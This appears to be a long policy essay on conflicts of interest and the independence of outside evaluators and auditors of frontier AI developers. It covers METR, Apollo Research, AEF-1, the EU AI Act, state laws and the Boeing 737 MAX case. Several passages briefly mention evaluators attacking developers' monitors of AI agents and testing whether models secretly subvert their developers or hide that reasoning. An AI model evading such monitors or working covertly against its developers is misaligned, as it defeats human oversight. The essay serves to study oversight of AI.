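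An evaluator's fear of losing access is an intimidation threat, even if nobody at the developer mentions it. The best evidence that a critical evaluator can keep its access is METR's experience with Anthropic. METR (2026) published an unfavourable review of Anthropic's reasoning about automated research in May, and Anthropic gave it much wider access in October. But METR also agreed that the risk was low, so its criticism didn't threaten a launch. Nobody knows whether a developer would invite an evaluator back after a finding that threatened a launch.

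A third problem is that evaluators may want to work for the company they are assessing. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, cites METR's disclosure that one of the people who assessed Anthropic's research speed in October was discussing a job there. Someone in that position has a reason to please a prospective employer, and perhaps to avoid annoying prospective colleagues. One person's conflict of interest matters less in a team that checks its members' work, and METR at least told its readers about this one.

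Friendships are the most common form of the familiarity threat. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet an auditor's legal standard of independence. This may overstate the problem, because accountants can often deal with a personal relationship by keeping the person concerned off the job. That would be hard if most of the team had such ties, and METR's statement doesn't show how many do.

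Embedding evaluators in a developer's offices will probably create more friendships with its staff, but it also gives evaluators more chances to notice things nobody meant to show them. A developer that refused to embed anyone for fear of familiarity would therefore give up a lot.

### Three sets of proposed rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its own *Governance* page. Under the standard, the developer must not control the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. AEF-1 also includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports.

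SecureBio, which follows AEF-1 when it tests models for biological risks, has published its own terms on editorial freedom. These bar developers from redacting its results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. Dangerous details and protected intellectual property can still be redacted, but SecureBio then tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass.

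In September 2026, after several chief executives had called for embedded evaluators, the forum organised an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

- **Independence:** frontier AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it, and never make a payment or reward depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
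- **Several viewpoints:** each company embeds more than one organisation and lets them report where they disagree with each other and with its employees.
- **Transparency:** evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that covers only a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation:** this includes protection from lawsuits and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
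- **Access:** evaluators get what a highly privileged employee would need for the same work, including private conversations with staff.

The letter attracted more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Other signatories run organisations that do outside evaluations or might be paid to do them, so they stand to benefit from more of this work. Their interest is no reason to reject the conditions, because most of them would also constrain the evaluators.

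*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. All developers would hire auditors on standard terms, so that none could shop around for a lenient one. A body would oversee the auditors, as the PCAOB does in US accounting.

Their other main proposal is a four-level scale that shows how much an audit relied on the company's own claims. The first level matches the best current practice. They recommend that the most advanced developers soon adopt the second, which requires more non-public information and covers the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

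| Question | AEF-1 | September 2026 letter | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer control the evaluator? | Not the developer under evaluation | No frontier AI company can own or govern it | No, auditors must be free of commercial influence |
| What about money? | Disclose conflicts | No other significant business and no pay tied to findings | Disclose relationships and find alternatives to payment by the developer |
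| Can staff move between the two? | Disclose simultaneous employment | Disclose and reduce conflicts in general | Only after a waiting period, in both directions |
| What can readers see? | The evaluator's disclosures | Findings and evidence, with narrow redactions | A public version, with the full report going to the board |

All three focus on ownership, money and jobs. None of the letter's five conditions mentions an evaluator's earlier work, although its general duty to disclose conflicts could cover it. Asking whether the evaluator has helped design any threshold, test or protection on which this assessment relies would deal with most cases.

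Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of checking only the ones a company prefers, which helps auditors avoid relying on the company's assumptions. But an auditor that uses the same criteria the next year will be relying on standards it set itself, so someone else should review the criteria from time to time.

### From pledges to contracts

METR did the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR carried out a six-day investigation at OpenAI with the nonprofit Redwood Research.

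In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to ongoing assessments of this kind, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic and OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, but Desai has a commercial interest in it as the head of a company that sells accredited AI assurance.

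Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that, as a first result, a team from METR would get employee-like access and publish its findings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

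Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no shares in the company they are evaluating and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement. Operational independence is harder for anyone who works in the developer's building and on its computers, although that dependence ends with the assignment.

METR's terms have varied. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had agreed to do it before the October announcement and expect different terms in future. For its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR could freely share its main conclusions but not most of the key evidence. Anthropic said it restricted the evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could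 not discuss.

Those disclosures show how large the gap is but don't fill it, so a regulator has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is at least an improvement. Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, worries about this reliance on trust in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so Cotra thinks outsiders need to see the evidence before anyone can develop good standards. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title.

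OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because assessors get only "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers. The work varies considerably between assessors.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims:

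- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests don't bring it out;
- models haven't attempted it inside the company;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks by staff, but it also gives the company some control over what Apollo can report from talking to employees, which is one of the main benefits of working on site. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

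Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) argues for assessments built around specific claims like these. Clear claims are easier to test and harder for a developer to retreat from later. Cotra objects that developers don't usually make safety claims precise enough to verify. Someone also has to choose the claims, and a poor choice could leave out the gang that Tarn's threat team set aside.

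METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. The second would test OpenAI's monitors, which METR has already stress-tested once. If OpenAI repairs the monitors as METR suggested, the second assessment could involve some self-review, though less than if METR had designed the repairs.

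Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation, and it could be very useful. But if Goodfire later gave an opinion on whether that training run was safe, it would be judging a process it had helped to fix.

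### Bak-Coleman's case against AEF-1

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, first criticized the forum's members for their connections to the industry. People who have invested in AI companies fund charities, those charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell. People involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1, and Bak-Coleman responded on 3 December 2026 with a second post that makes five main objections to the standard.

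The first concerns recent jobs, and the text supports it. One checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the developer last month or will join it next month can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, whose authors must disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. But AEF-1 also requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and a job offer is plainly one. The standard covers the problem in general terms but has no specific question about it, and people filling in a checklist tend to answer only the questions on it. METR answered no to the question about simultaneous work and disclosed the job talks anyway.

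One of Bak-Coleman's examples concerns self-review as well as money. A researcher consulted for OpenAI on persuasion, and OpenAI lists them as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. The researcher later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of how models, including GPT-4o, behave towards people with mental health problems. Readers would want to know about the earlier work, but it creates a self-review threat only if the evaluation relied on it. It may not have, since the two subjects are quite different.

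Bak-Coleman's second objection is that AEF-1 doesn't rule out control of the evaluator by the provider's competitors. The text again supports the objection. AEF-1 requires that the system provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", but that clause doesn't cover competitors, although another requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding. Goodfire is a current example, since Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 and it now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it. The September letter partly addresses this because its ban on ownership and governance applies to all frontier AI companies, but a minority shareholder might not count as an owner.

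The third objection is that AEF-1 is too lax about family, friends and colleagues. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister before evaluating it, and says that no question on the checklist would reveal this. The general duty to disclose conflicts should cover it, but an evaluator who wanted to keep quiet could argue that nobody had asked. The accountants' Code is more explicit, with rules for "immediate family", meaning spouses and dependants, and for "close family", which includes parents and siblings.

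Bak-Coleman's fourth objection is that AEF-1 can't stop hopes of future access from influencing an evaluation. This is true, but it would apply to any standard that evaluators adopt for themselves. Wick can promise to be candid, but it can't make Tarn invite it back. The letter's condition on retaliation comes closer to solving this problem because it is addressed to developers, though it protects funding and legal safety more clearly than future access.

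AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, because its clause on control applies to the developer and not to a shareholder who donates to the evaluator. METR's ban on donations from frontier companies' employees has a similar gap, because it doesn't mention investors. This matters in practice because METR lists among its supporters the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

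The effect of such a stake on an evaluation is less clear. A donor with shares in a developer would gain from a favourable report, but may have donated out of fear of AI and want a severe one. The money also goes through intermediaries before it reaches the report's writer. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and former employees have sold theirs, and answers that the public's trust depends on the whole structure rather than on anyone's intentions.

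That argument is about independence in appearance, and METR accepts a version of it. Under its policy, staff are to write down any potential conflicts and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. This is close to the accountants' third-party test and has the same weakness.

Closing these gaps would mostly mean more disclosure, and disclosure can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking people to estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who had seen the jar more closely gave them suggestions, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to reveal their incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators allowed for the bias, but not enough. Professional evaluators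 have reputations to protect and may behave better, but a developer shouldn't assume that disclosing a conflict resolves it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology do more than require disclosure. Bak-Coleman notes that members of their guideline panels with a relevant tie to a company, including a competitor, can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

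### Who pays and who chooses

A financial conflict of interest is easier to prevent than to disclose, but changing who pays achieves little if the developer still chooses the evaluator. METR receives no fees, yet it could assess Anthropic and OpenAI only because they gave it access.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | The evaluator depends on it for income and future work |
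| Donations | Charities and individuals | Usually the developer, by granting access | Donors may have interests of their own, and may stop giving |
| Pooled fund | Developers jointly | Whoever runs the fund | Developers may run it |
| Insurance | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | The insurer cares only about losses it would have to cover |
| Public assignment | Developers, through fees | A public body | It needs political independence and enough qualified evaluators |

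Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund, on the grounds that donations are too unpredictable and too small. Frontier developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would recruit the first members and provide the initial money. With a pool, no single developer could punish an evaluator by refusing to pay. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body. If it also chose which evaluators to fund, they would have to please the industry instead of one company, which might discourage anyone who thought the whole industry was careless.

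Insurers have a better reason to want the truth, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require frontier developers that sell to governments to carry explicit cover. They also suggest that insurers help fund research on audit quality. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $50 billion, so it has little reason to pay for a study of the larger accident. Insurance would therefore probably work better for ordinary harms than for the catastrophes that are the main subject of developers' risk reports.

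The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the arrangement closest to the Gujarat reforms. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors would then not depend on the developers they audit for their fees or future assignments. The federation prefers public oversight of private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more political influence. The clearinghouse would need protection from the same influence.

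The clearinghouse's biggest weakness is that developers could choose whether to join, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out, as it can now. The small number of evaluators is another problem. If only six organisations can assess a biology test, and two helped write it while another has just hired from the developer, the clearinghouse has three left to choose from.

Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments among the options for AI, which would make it harder for a developer to prepare for a visit. A second organisation would have to repeat a random part of the evaluators' work to check them as well, as the colleges did in Gujarat. The overseer of auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose could arrange this.

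### What developers do with the findings

There is little public evidence on whether outside findings change what developers do. The clearest changes are to documents. After METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic planned revisions to it. The criterion Anthropic was using by August also partly addresses METR's complaint about full automation, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change.

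It is easier for a developer to change a report than to delay a model. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, while banks can't revoke the authority of the supervisors to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators. Apollo Research, which has accepted similar work at OpenAI, also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

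To give the findings more weight, Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee formally responsible for answering them. The developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, a plan for adopting them and regular progress reports. If Wick told Tarn that the six near misses might have come from a shortened time limit, readers could then find out whether Tarn had rerun the exercises. Wick could take a serious or unresolved concern to Tarn's board. If the board did nothing, Wick could take it to a government body as these arrangements mature.

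## What the law accepts: self-declaration, certificates and required audits

A government body can act on an evaluator's concern only if it has the legal power to do so. Most AI law lets a developer vouch for its own model. When the law requires an outside reviewer, the reviewer usually has a narrower job than deciding whether the model is safe. The independence rules also tend to cover the reviewer's financial ties more thoroughly than its earlier work.

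### Internal control and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. This process, called conformity assessment, has two main routes.

Under internal control, the provider does the whole assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a first-party declaration. It consists almost entirely of self-review, because every check relies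 on documents and processes that the provider produced.

On the other route, a notified body does the assessment. Notified bodies are testing or certification organisations that a national authority has approved for the purpose. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, can run its own tests, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied.

Most uses on the Act's list need only internal control. The exception is biometrics, such as remote face recognition, where the provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied official technical standards. If those standards don't exist, or the provider has followed only some of them, it must go to a notified body. This fits the accountants' view that self-review is less of a threat when the work requires less judgement. AI in products that already need outside checks under other EU laws, such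 as many medical devices, goes through those procedures instead.

EU legislators relied so much on self-assessment because, as they explain in the Act's preamble, professional certifiers have experience of product safety but not of the other kinds of risk on the list. They therefore limited outside assessment for the time being.

The Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors can't be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. It also can't do anything that might conflict with its independence of judgement, particularly consultancy. Under these rules, Wick couldn't advise Tarn on a system and then certify it.

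Providers don't have to do any of this yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

A frontier model is not in itself a high-risk system. If Tarn used its model to build a tool for ranking job applicants, the tool would need a conformity assessment. The model would come under separate rules for general-purpose AI, which do not involve notified bodies or certificates.

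### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Under those rules, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce any "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code drawn up by independent experts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

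The Code's safety chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, goes further on outside evaluation than developers' own policies. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy provides for it "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies.

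The evaluators must get adequate access, information and time, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Developers can't store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means. It proposes three levels, from asking the model questions with little background information to full access to its internal workings. Evaluators have often had much less time than the Code suggests. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

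Appendix 3.5 requires outside tests, but the developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable, using the outsiders' results as part of its evidence. If an independent laboratory had run its own hacking exercises on Tarn's model, the results would have been a useful check on Tarn's score of 17, but Tarn's staff would still have decided what both sets of results meant.

Under the Code, an evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. It also needs suitable conflict-of-interest policies. The definition doesn't mention earlier work, so Wick could probably still qualify if it had recommended Tarn's threshold without charging for it.

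An evaluation team can show its expertise by having designed a widely used test for the risk in question. This is a sensible qualification because few people know more about a test than its designers, but it means that some evaluators will interpret results from tests they wrote themselves.

### When the Code excuses a developer from outside evaluation

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. There are three conditions:

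- the developer can't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Tarn may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If its next model solved 18 exercises instead of 17, Tarn would decide whether the gain was minor, and would be relying on its earlier conclusion that the first model was acceptable.

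The Code limits this kind of self-review. A reference model must either have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to compare each model only with the last one and let risk rise in small steps, as Tarn could. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full process for the newer model.

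However, a reference model may never have had an outside evaluation. It could predate the Code, or the developer could have used the second exception when assessing it. If the model was assessed under the Code, the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules) must have received the report on it, but doesn't have to have approved it.

The second exception covers developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. They must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is hard to do without while evaluators are scarce, but it leaves the developer to judge how much the missing evidence matters.

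### How the AI Office may score evaluators

The AI Office is working out which evaluators should count as qualified and independent. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report in October, describes a planned system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Participants gave mostly positive feedback but asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The Office says its views may change as the field develops.

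The scoring could make it harder for developers to choose a weak or friendly evaluator. But the Commission mentions the same three kinds of influence as the Code (managerial, financial and operational), so an evaluator could presumably score well and still have a self-review threat. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop, the proposal also applies only to evaluators that developers engage, not to experts whom the Commission appoints to run its own evaluations.

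A second workshop, planned for January 2027, may address self-review more directly. It concerns embedded evaluations, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November lists cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators among the possible topics. Rotating evaluators within one organisation would reduce the self-review threat from earlier reports but wouldn't remove it.

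The AI Office can also check developers directly. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access won't be enough, because the Office must enforce the rules using definitions that come partly from developers. Developers choose what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The Code already makes them partly visible, since signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk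 assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, but the public has no right to see them. A customer of Tarn couldn't find out why the engineers stopped elicitation after a week, though a regulator who knew to ask could.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table is based mainly on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

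| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
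| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and New York let a developer vouch for itself if it does so publicly. Its framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and protections, but Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described policy commitment rather than an audit requirement. A developer that rarely used outsiders could comply by accurately saying so.

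Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

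The developer makes the redactions, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. A regulator in Illinois will therefore depend on the auditor's judgement, much as readers of METR's redacted reports depend on METR's.

### What "independent" means in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, doesn't define "independent", but it does set some conditions. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, and its report must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them.

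The Illinois Act does not expressly bar a firm from auditing a developer it has advised. A consultancy could help Tarn write its safety framework in 2027 and audit Tarn's compliance with it in 2028. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would at least bar the consultancy from having other significant business with Tarn at the time of the evaluation, but the Act has no such condition.

A court might still find that the law limits audits by firms that have advised the developer. The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and US professional auditing standards restrict auditors who have provided other services. One could also argue that a consultancy hoping for more work has a financial interest in its client. But the requirement about standards may cover only how the auditor carries out the work, and "financial interest" usually means something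 like shares or a loan. Until a court rules on the wording, a careful developer would do better to hire an auditor that hasn't advised it.

Even an auditor with no history at the company could face a self-review threat after the first year. If it finds material deviations from the law, its report must include any recommendations for improving the developer's processes. The following year, the same firm could be judging processes it had recommended. Illinois doesn't require developers to change auditors, and finding a new one may be difficult. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

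### Complying with a framework the developer wrote

The bigger limitation of the Illinois audit is that it tests compliance with a law that doesn't set any thresholds or say how demanding they should be. The law requires the developer to write and follow a framework that describes how the developer defines its thresholds. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law.

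Tarn could probably pass a required audit. An auditor would find that it had set a threshold of 20 exercises, run the tests, recorded a score of 17 and obtained the approvals its framework required. If the framework assumed that the attacker was a lone amateur, the auditor would have no duty to ask about a gang. The audit would show that Tarn had followed its framework, without establishing whether the framework was good enough to protect anyone.

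Compliance audits are still useful. A company that quietly ignored its own policy would be more dangerous than one that followed a mediocre policy, and outsiders currently have few ways to tell the two apart. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. There is no accepted standard for an adequate framework, so an auditor that judged adequacy would largely be substituting its own opinion for the developer's.

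But penalties for breaking one's own framework can encourage developers to make vaguer promises. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to do "appropriate" elicitation than a promise to do a second week of it.

Illinois also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is fair to developers who make honest mistakes, but it makes the ban less effective against errors caused by self-review than against dishonesty. Tarn's staff, for example, sincerely believed that their model was below the threshold.

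Under the Act, staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can also report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. An evaluator at Tarn who thought the threat scenario was dangerously narrow might be protected in reporting it. Anthropic's 2024 reporting process, by contrast, covered only breaches of the company's policy.

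### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A developer can also obtain a certificate voluntarily. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. An outside certifier checks that the management system meets the standard and that the organisation follows it.

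For this certificate, the organisation assesses its own risks and decides how to deal with them, and the certifier examines how it does so. The certificate doesn't attest that any model is safe. Anthropic obtained one from Schellman in January 2025. It is reasonable evidence that Anthropic manages its AI in an orderly way, but weak evidence of whether Claude could help someone build a weapon. A certificate also covers only the activities in its stated scope, so a buyer should check what those are.

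ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI, such as what auditors need to know and how much time they should spend. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists self-review as a threat to impartiality and gives the example of a certifier that audits a management system after advising the client on it. Certifiers can't offer such consultancy at all. If a related company has advised the client, the recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years before certifying the client's system.

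| Outsider | What it examines | Can it have advised the developer on the same matter? |
|---|---|---|
| EU notified body | A high-risk AI system and its provider's quality management | No |
| Evaluator under the EU Code | A frontier model's capabilities and protections | The definition of independence doesn't address this |
| Illinois auditor | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | No express bar, but it must disclose conflicts |
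| ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | A management system | No |

The clearest rules against self-review therefore apply to outsiders who don't test frontier models for catastrophic risks. This is possibly because product certification is old enough to have learned from its mistakes, while legislators writing AI laws worried about finding anyone qualified to do the work. Legislators could still adopt the certifiers' two-year wait, perhaps only for people who advised on the threshold or test under review.

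### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

A regulator can also keep the final decision but let the company's staff do much of the work that decision relies on. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for decades. It must certify each new aircraft design, and it can authorise a manufacturer to run a unit of its own employees who act on the FAA's behalf. They review test results and analyses and decide whether parts of the design comply with the FAA's rules. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, its unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

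Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had judged the risk acceptable because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful at low speeds, but didn't properly update the safety documents it gave the FAA.

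In October 2019, a panel of international aviation authorities reported that the FAA had been too little involved with MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. In September 2020, the House transportation committee found that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known important safety information and not passed it on. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% said they were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

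Self-review was only one of the problems. Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions resembles Tarn's threat scenario, since later safety work relied on it and Boeing did not correct it. The survey also describes intimidation. Self-interest was another problem, because Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

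Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, and it can penalise company supervisors who interfere with their work. It can't delegate decisions about critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the same law found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

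The FAA defended delegation mainly by arguing that the agency couldn't do without it. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that bringing all the work inside the agency would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Defenders could also point out that flying had been very safe for many years under the same system, and that the manufacturer's engineers know the design better than any inspector. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary supported keeping delegation.

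The staffing argument is a strong reason to keep delegation, but a much weaker reason to delegate a few crucial judgements. The FAA didn't need 10,000 people to question how quickly a pilot would react. An AI regulator with a small staff could review Tarn's threat scenario, threshold and reasons for stopping elicitation, while the company runs the 40 exercises.

The comparison also makes current AI regulation look stronger than it is. Boeing's employees made their judgements under authority delegated by the FAA, which could refuse to certify the aircraft and kept the 737 MAX grounded for 20 months after the second crash. Frontier developers in the US and EU generally don't need a certificate before they release a model, so their staff make similar judgements without delegated authority. Adopting the FAA's system, even in the form that failed, would give AI regulators more control than they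 have now.

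## Where the comparison with auditing breaks

Financial auditors have detailed rules to apply, and the accounts they examine don't react to them. The same is true of aircraft certification, where the FAA has detailed rules and a wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. People who evaluate frontier models often have neither detailed rules nor a subject that behaves the same way when it is being tested. These are two of eight differences between auditing and AI evaluation that affect how well the idea of a self-review threat carries over and how much an independent reviewer can help.

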